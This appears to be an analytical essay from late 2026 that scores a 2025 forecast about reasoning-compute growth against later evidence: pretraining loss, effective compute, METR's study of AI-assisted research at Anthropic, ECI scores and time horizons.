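1. Collect the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's conventional GPT models, and fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score for each amount of compute.
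2. Find the point on the curve where the score equals o1's, and read off the compute.
3. Divide by the compute used for GPT-4o.

By this measure, o1's improvement over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to making the pretraining run about nine times larger, though OpenAI probably used less than 20% more compute to train o1. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet gave a factor between 1 and 100, with a central estimate around 10. On these benchmarks, that is plausibly a larger gain than the transformer brought, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

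The number is less precise than it sounds because an S-curve is flat near the top, where small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. For example, on a curve where ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 88%, going from 50% to 55% takes 1.26 times the compute, and going from 90% to 95% takes 2.4 times.

The fit also credits compute with improvements that came from better pretraining methods, because later GPT models had more compute as well. It therefore overstates the effect of extra compute and understates the gain from reasoning training. However, the ninefold figure includes the benefit of longer answers, which inflates it as a measure of the training alone. For very large gains, the equivalent pretraining run would be impossible because there isn't enough text.

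Reasoning training also helped unevenly. In about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, the reasoning models did no better. In most of the rest, they scored more than five percentage points higher. Scores barely improved on creative writing or on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Patel and Kourabi had cited o3's skill at this task as a sign that reasoning training carries over to tasks it doesn't cover, so the GeoBench results weaken their example.

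### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining hardly seemed to improve for nearly three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The loss fell quickly starting with GPT-5.3.

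| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | GPT-3.5: 0.99; GPT-4: 0.91 | Claude 1: 0.313 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o: 0.904 | Claude 3 Opus: 0.295; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.279 |
| Early 2025 | GPT-4.5: 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 0.279 |
| April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.250 |
| Best released by November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2: 0.237 |
| November 2026, internal | 0.732 | 0.225 |

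The first two OpenAI figures are rounded ones from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 机器之心.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the second line's fall from February to November would have taken more than five years. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

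At least three explanations are possible besides the obvious one that OpenAI used more compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much a larger training run contributed.

**Delayed advances.** OpenAI may have kept finding better ways to pretrain models during 2024 and 2025 without using them in its main products. It was building one reasoning model after another on GPT-4o, so any improvements would not have shown up until it trained a new base model, when several years' worth would have appeared at once. OpenAI could reach a lower loss by early 2025 when it was willing to pay for a bigger model, as it did with GPT-4.5. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times the rate before 2026 but far below 0.156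 a year.

Anthropic's record fits this explanation fairly well. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, the loss of its released models fell by 15%, from 0.279 to 0.237. OpenAI's fell by 16%. The test sets differ, so the near match may be luck, but the companies seem to have reduced loss by similar amounts at different times. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR also thinks part of the contrast arises because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

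METR judges that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The size of the speedup depends on whether unreleased models are included. Loss fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, and by 0.025 from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The second drop took seven months, a rate of 0.043 a year, compared with about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

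**AI-assisted research.** Models may have helped OpenAI's staff find better pretraining methods, but they are unlikely to have caused the start of the break. The models released around February 2026 used methods that OpenAI must have settled on earlier, when AI agents were weaker. Pachocki's forecast is also evidence against AI assistance being the main cause so far. He writes that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI brought to mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to that burst.

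Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. The test data is code, and developers keep adjusting how much code they include in pretraining, so a model trained on more code would do better on this test without being better at everything. Kaplan lists other ways the loss can move on its own, such as a change in how the learning rate falls at the end of training.

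The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, is another possible source of error. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have about 5% higher loss per token, because each token contains more to predict. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to 0.861 in the old units, and the years before 2026 would look less flat. Correcting for this could make the break smaller, but the tokenizer change can't explain a fall that happened after it.

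An artifact also wouldn't easily explain why the later models are so much better at hard problems. OpenAI says its groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. I therefore give most weight to delayed advances and more compute as explanations.

The next models should help to show why the loss has been falling. If old advances all arrived together, the fall should soon slow, whereas AI-assisted research would tend to keep it going. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace METR fitted, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about eleven weeks, or by early 2027.

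### Why the capability indexes show no matching break

Scores on capability tests did not start rising faster in early 2026, on either the ECI or METR's own index, though they might have been expected to if pretraining improved several times faster from then. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason on December 5, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Progress in this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss barely changes, and both indexes let models use tokens flexibly.

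A steady rise in an index could hide a break in the trend of one of its sources. In an invented example, better pretrained base models added 2 points to the index in 2025 and better use of tokens added 10. In 2026, base models added 8 points and better use of tokens added 4. The index rose by 12 points in both years, although the contribution from pretraining quadrupled.

The equal-loss pairs show that the first half of this happened, since o1 and o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. The second half is a hypothesis. For it to be true, gains from token use must have slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining rose, and by a similar amount. That would be a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and chips from one to the other.

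A given fall in loss may also add fewer points than it used to. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would add 50 points by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, only 27.4 points above o3, and that includes everything OpenAI gained from RL in the meantime. One pair of models is a poor basis for a conversion rate, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that nobody can yet predict capability from loss.

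### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer get the same model from less compute. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

$$E = C \times A$$

Effective compute is raw compute C, measured in FLOP, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, the number of FLOP that a reference year's methods would need to match one FLOP used with today's methods. If raw compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, raw compute contributes 0.60 orders of magnitude and efficiency 0.78, so efficiency accounts for 56% of the growth.

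| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6× | 24× | 2.2 |
| 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 2.6 |
| none | 6× | 6× | 3.9 |
| 4× | none | 4× | 5.0 |

On these assumptions, a slowdown in compute growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year would delay a thousandfold rise by only about five months. The delay is short mainly because efficiency is assumed to grow sixfold a year, and efficiency is much harder to measure than compute. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year.

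Kaplan gives methods even more weight in his account of Anthropic's recent models. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, so much that total training compute is much less informative about a model than its loss. He also thinks a developer that put no limit on its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for any single run. This is more plausible if efficiency grows sixfold a year, because such a run would then match a 3.6×10²⁷ FLOP run that used the methods of two years earlier.

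He has seen data that outsiders haven't, and the modest size of most Claude runs is evidence for his view. But "algorithmic progress" is a broad category in this calculation. Epoch AI's estimate treats reasoning training itself as an algorithmic improvement, because it gave a ninefold gain for less than 20% more compute. The count for a single run may also leave out the compute a company uses for experiments and for writing synthetic training data, in which case any gains from that compute show up as efficiency.

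Reasoning training and better methods overlap, so progress can't be divided into separate shares for each of them and pretraining. For o1, RL was a new method that needed little compute. By the time xAI trained Grok 4, RL took half the compute, and a further tenfold rise in RL compute would count mainly as compute growth. Kaplan adds that a company facing a limit on pretraining could move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, which would make the categories even harder to separate.

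### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

If methods matter this much, so does the pace at which researchers improve them, and AI now does part of that work. METR studied AI's effect on that pace at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

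METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% estimate means that Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI help.

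The doubling is itself uncertain. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.4. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup in each case, its contribution ranges from 8% to 152% of the old pace.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers, and METR could still share its highest-level conclusions. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

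A comment from late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page on LessWrong, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic's speedup may be the same effect of large-scale reasoning RL, arriving later.

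The equal-loss data give this some support. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained 7.6 points over the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half of OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o1, which left room for a bigger gain later. METR's remark about late 2025 is also consistent with a bigger later gain, so the main dispute is over what has sustained the pace since then.

The arrival of a larger family of models could account for another part. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index with different trend lines. A jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the points well, but there are so few models that several explanations fit. METR had argued against a jump alone, whereas this version also includes some acceleration, though less than a doubling.

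### Whether better methods depend on more compute

If better methods drive most progress, a limit on reasoning compute looks less serious, assuming methods would keep improving at the same rate when compute grows more slowly. There are two reasons to doubt that assumption.

Researchers need chips to test ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, more labor can make up for missing compute, but doubling the pace of progress with no additional compute would take 3.5 times as much labor. A hundred times as much labor would raise the pace about 13-fold. In other models of research, the speedup has a ceiling, because beyond some point extra researchers, human or artificial, would only wait for experiments to finish.

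Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the Anthropic assessment counts against the most extreme version of these views, in which extra labor hardly helps unless compute growth also accelerates. Progress roughly doubled even though growth in training compute did not speed up. This result doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute would limit the speedup to several times today's pace. He adds that hiring or compute for experiments could have grown faster than before, which would explain some of the gain.

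The other reason is that some methods may only pay off in large runs. Davidson calls these scale-dependent algorithms. A company that stopped enlarging its runs would stop discovering them and would get less from the ones it had. Efficiency would then depend on compute, which we can write as

$$A = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

where a stands for improvements that work at any scale and α for how strongly efficiency rises with the size of a run. If α is zero, the two are independent, as in the earlier example. If it is larger, part of the sixfold yearly growth in efficiency is really a result of the fourfold growth in compute. With α at 0.5, for instance, fourfold compute growth doubles efficiency, and improvements that work at any scale only have to supply the remaining factor of three.

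| α | Effective growth with 4× compute | With 2.5× compute | With no compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24× | 15× | 6× |
| 0.5 | 24× | 12× | 3× |
| 1 | 24× | 9.4× | 1.5× |

All three rows give the same result while compute grows fourfold a year, so we can't tell from past trends which is right. If compute stopped growing, effective compute would increase sixfold a year in the first row but only 50% a year in the last. If compute growth instead slowed to 2.5-fold a year, growth in effective compute would fall by less, even at the highest α.

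Most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs were modest in size, which is some evidence against a high α, because the methods behind those models worked without the very largest runs. But the runs may still have grown severalfold while staying below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company's total compute certainly grew fast. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Neither company has yet had to improve its methods with a fixed supply of chips.

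## Whether progress slowed when the forecast said it might

Josh You estimated that the rapid growth in reasoning compute would end by about May 2026 and that progress might slow after that. xAI had practically reached the limit by July 2025 with Grok 4. If models are released a few months after their training runs, a slowdown should have appeared between late 2025 and late 2026.

The size of any slowdown would depend on how much RL compute had been contributing to progress. If all progress came from RL compute, the pace would have dropped to a fifth of its earlier rate, or to a third if training methods kept improving as fast as Amodei guessed. A milder slowdown would return progress to its pace before reasoning models. Epoch AI fits a trend to the best reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which stood at 149.0 in early July 2025 and 160.7 in early May 2026. The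 table uses those values as starting points and gives the top score to expect on November 9, 2026.

| Pace after the turning point | Turn in July 2025 | Turn in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (no slowdown) | 168 | 168 |
| 6 points a year (pace before reasoning models) | 157 | 164 |
| a third of 14 | 155 | 163 |
| a fifth of 14 | 153 | 162 |

On that day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is higher than any figure in the table, including the one for no slowdown.

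### An uneven climb

The rates of 6 and 14 points a year come from two straight lines, each fitted only to models that set a record when they came out. The 6-point rate is based on 10 models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The 14-point rate is based on 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The faster line, extended to mid-November, gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the top of that range, which would be unusual but not impossible if the trend had continued unchanged. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was well inside the range. Epoch AI changed its scoring method that autumn, but this moved the scores of the stronger models by only about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

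A straight line can hide shorter slow periods, and there were two. The table below gives the pace between selected record-setting models.

| From | To | Points gained | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | o3, April 2025 | 10.4 | 18 |
| o3, April 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 3.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 11.4 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 12.3 | 22 |

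In the six months after o3, progress slowed almost to its pace before reasoning models, and xAI reached its limit in the middle of that period. But the scores of o3 and GPT-5 Pro are each uncertain by about two points either way, so the true gain from o3 to GPT-5 Pro could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about seven points. Anyone who picks the endpoints after seeing the scores can also find a slow stretch in most trends.

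The last row obscures the other slow period. Between late April and the start of September 2026, the record rose by less than one point, from 161.7 to 162.5. This was just after the deadline in Josh You's forecast, and the pace was close to the one-fifth rate. The record then rose by more than 11 points over the next ten weeks, but on September 1 there was some reason to think the slowdown had arrived.

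The rate of 6 points a year may also be a low baseline, because the trend starts just after the large step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 113 in June 2023, 13 points less than GPT-4. The first GPT-3.5 result in Epoch AI's longer dataset dates from March 2022, a year before GPT-4. If that early version was about as good as the later Turbo, the index rose by roughly 13 points in the year before GPT-4, close to the rate for reasoning models. A return to 6 points a year would then be a return to an unusually slow pace.

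### Time horizons

The other long record is METR's time horizon, which measures ability on software tasks by how long they take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out the length at which each model succeeds half the time. The usual curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

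where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task exactly as long as the horizon gives a success rate of 50%.

Historically, the horizon doubled about every 210 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The horizon grows 3.3 times in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and 6.5 times if it doubles every 135 days. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in RL might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress did speed up, but not by that much.

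Progress showed no sign of slowing that winter either. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12 hours. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the old trend. By March she considered this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

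She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 would be hardly better than its predecessor, and at the top it would be 13 times better. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had estimated how long humans take instead of measuring it.

Horizon estimates are also sensitive to small changes in success rate, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.53. At that slope, raising the model's success rate on one-hour tasks from 80% to 82% would lengthen its 50% horizon by more than a quarter. Todd estimated from other benchmarks that Claude Mythos would reach about 40 hours, which was longer than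 any task in METR's collection.

METR had already enlarged its task collection in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with the new tasks, and most results stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. By November it needed much longer tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot.

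The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole trend line but doesn't change its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

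The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI models as they get longer. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with horizons of roughly five and nine minutes, were in this range, so part of the growth in 2024 probably overstates the underlying improvement. The growth from late 2025 on began well above it, so this unevenness can't mask a slowdown in the newer models.

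### Where progress may be slower

Progress could still have slowed on work that these measures leave out. METR's November update included tasks that need judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

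These results show that models are weak at such work. Finding out whether they are improving more slowly than before would require running the same tests on older models. To address pace, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data on how staff use AI with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

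This is a serious objection to treating METR's horizons as the length of job a company can give a model. It is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because the comparison covers only a few months at one company and leaves out earlier years. Staff may also give better models messier work, which would make the internal horizon grow more slowly than the models' ability.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

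Judging a change of pace by eye is unreliable with so few models, so in April 2026 Epoch AI tested for one formally. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark.

The two new indexes had to combine questions of very different difficulty. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI used a standard model from educational testing, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is

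$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A model answers a question correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The larger *a* is, the more sharply the question separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, which represents a constant pace. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed a single break wherever it best fit the data. The other five accelerate smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

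A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models' scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024, predicted the scores that followed, added one more model to the data, and repeated. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI also left out individual models to see whether a different curve then predicted best, and tried four ways of choosing which releases to count.

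The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the test gives good evidence of a speedup but can't determine the growth rate. This matters for forecasts because two straight lines and a hyperbola can match the same few years of scores, yet the lines imply that the faster pace stays constant, while the hyperbola implies that it keeps rising.

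WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line fit its data best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent RL at such restricted conditions. If that is right, the exception supports the view that RL and the changes that came with it caused the speedup elsewhere. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

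A more basic criticism is that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts this with temperature, where one degree is always the same amount of heat, and points out that a small gain in a benchmark score can be a very large gain in capability, or the opposite. Steady progress on one scale could therefore be slowing or accelerating on another.

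A sudden change of pace is less vulnerable to this than a gradual one. Suppose y(t) is a score over time and g(y) is the same score on some other smooth scale. The new slope is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(y(t)) = g'(y)\,y'(t)$$

If the score doesn't jump at the break, g′(y) is the same just before and after it, so a doubling of pace on one scale is a doubling on every other. Changing the scale could turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line, but it couldn't remove a sharp break. Scores did jump when reasoning models arrived, so the exact factor of two to three is less certain.

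The test used data available in April 2026, a month before the forecast's deadline. It can't show what happened afterward.

### Three explanations and what they imply for 2027

The explanation closest to Josh You's argument is that increasing RL was a one-time push. While developers moved compute into RL, models improved unusually fast, and once RL had its full share, the old pace would return from a higher starting point. If the horizon's doubling time falls from d to d′ for a period T, the models end up ahead of the old trend by

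$$T\left(\frac{d}{d'} - 1\right)$$

At Greenblatt's rates for 2024 and 2025, the lead would have been about eight months by the end of 2025, assuming the 135-day pace lasted all year. That is consistent with a push worth less than a year of progress. If the horizon then doubled every four months throughout 2026, the lead would have grown to about 17 months. The push has therefore lasted longer and added more progress than this explanation implied in 2025. The explanation could still be right if OpenAI and Anthropic reached their limits much later than xAI did, in which case the slowdown would come in 2027.

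The second explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. After its speedup, OpenAI led by so much that its trend nearly matched the industry's until Anthropic caught up. On this account, the overall trend didn't double twice, though it would have if a second cause had been added to the first.

Anthropic's scores fit well. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 24 points a year from then to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's scores fit less well. They rose by 14 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, but GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which implies about 22 points a year since April. If later models confirm this, OpenAI's progress has sped up a second time.

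That second speedup might also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. If so, the delayed advances that may explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss would also explain the rise in its scores. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

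The third explanation is that AI assistance began to speed up AI research in 2026, as METR tentatively concluded about Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that the company's pace had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so the baseline already included reasoning models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the faster pace is 29 points a year, the figure dprkay uses.

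Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the acceleration could compound, because better models would do more of the research that produces the next ones. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

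Todd had been more skeptical in the spring. He thought AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, but that overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs compute. He considered Mythos more likely to be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run, and proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also beat the ECI trend. Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on the trend in June, GPT-6 Astra was a little above it, and Fable 5.2 was well above it. These results make a fluke less likely, but they don't show whether the cause was AI-assisted research, larger training runs, or delayed improvements in pretraining.

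The explanations lead to quite different predictions for 2027. The table starts from a score of 174 in November 2026. The last row shows what would happen if the pace doubled over a year, and is only an illustration.

| Explanation | Points per year | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL was one push, now over | 6 | 178 | 181 |
| OpenAI's delayed improvements arrived; the 2024–2026 trend resumes | 14 | 183 | 190 |
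| Each company sped up once and keeps its new pace | 24 | 189 | 201 |
| AI-assisted research compounds | 24, then rising | 193 | 216 |

If Fable 5.2 was a lucky outlier, every figure should be a few points lower. Past scores scattered about five points either side of the trend, so if progress stays fast, the scores could rule out the one-push explanation by mid-2027. Distinguishing a constant fast pace from a compounding one would probably take until the end of that year. Even then, a steady 24 points a year would not show whether RL or AI assistance was sustaining it.

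### Scoring the forecast

The essay made several claims, and the evidence for them varies:

| Claim in May 2025 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning compute can't keep growing tenfold every few months | Correct |
| It catches up with the largest runs, perhaps within a year | Correct for xAI; not for DeepSeek by December 2025; unknown for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| After that it grows about fourfold a year | Can't be scored |
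| Progress in reasoning models may slow | No lasting slowdown in the ECI or time horizons |

The first claim was almost certain to be right, but it can now be checked against actual models. If o3's RL used only 10²³ FLOP, the lowest estimate based on DeepSeek's disclosures, a tenfold rise every four months would have brought RL compute to nearly 6×10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. That is about six times the highest outside estimate for the entire training of any model, 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, and more than 50 times the limit Kaplan gives for most of the year's Claude models. Higher estimates for o3 make the gap larger, so growth at that pace must have ended.

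The timing of Josh You's forecast seems about right for xAI. But he based the growth rate on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI hasn't published the RL compute of o3 or any later model. Neither the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's upper bound separates RL from pretraining. DeepSeek seems to have had plenty of room left to scale at the end of 2025.

People outside the companies would need figures from several successive models to tell whether reasoning compute has settled at fourfold growth. Growth may have been slower if developers preferred to use chips for experiments, or faster if they are still moving compute out of pretraining.

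Progress did not slow by the date the essay suggested. Josh You said only that it might, and gave no probability, so the outcome doesn't make him wrong, but it does count against the stronger claim in some headlines. Nobody can observe how fast models would have improved if RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months. Growth in RL compute may have slowed and held progress back, while better pretraining and methods more than made up for it.

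To test the forecast, outsiders would need the FLOP and chip hours that OpenAI and Anthropic used for RL on each model since o3. If those figures flattened in late 2025, models kept improving for a year without rapid growth in RL compute, so progress depends on that growth much less than the essay suggested. If they flattened only in late 2026, the available scores come from models trained before then, and the effect on progress is still untested.
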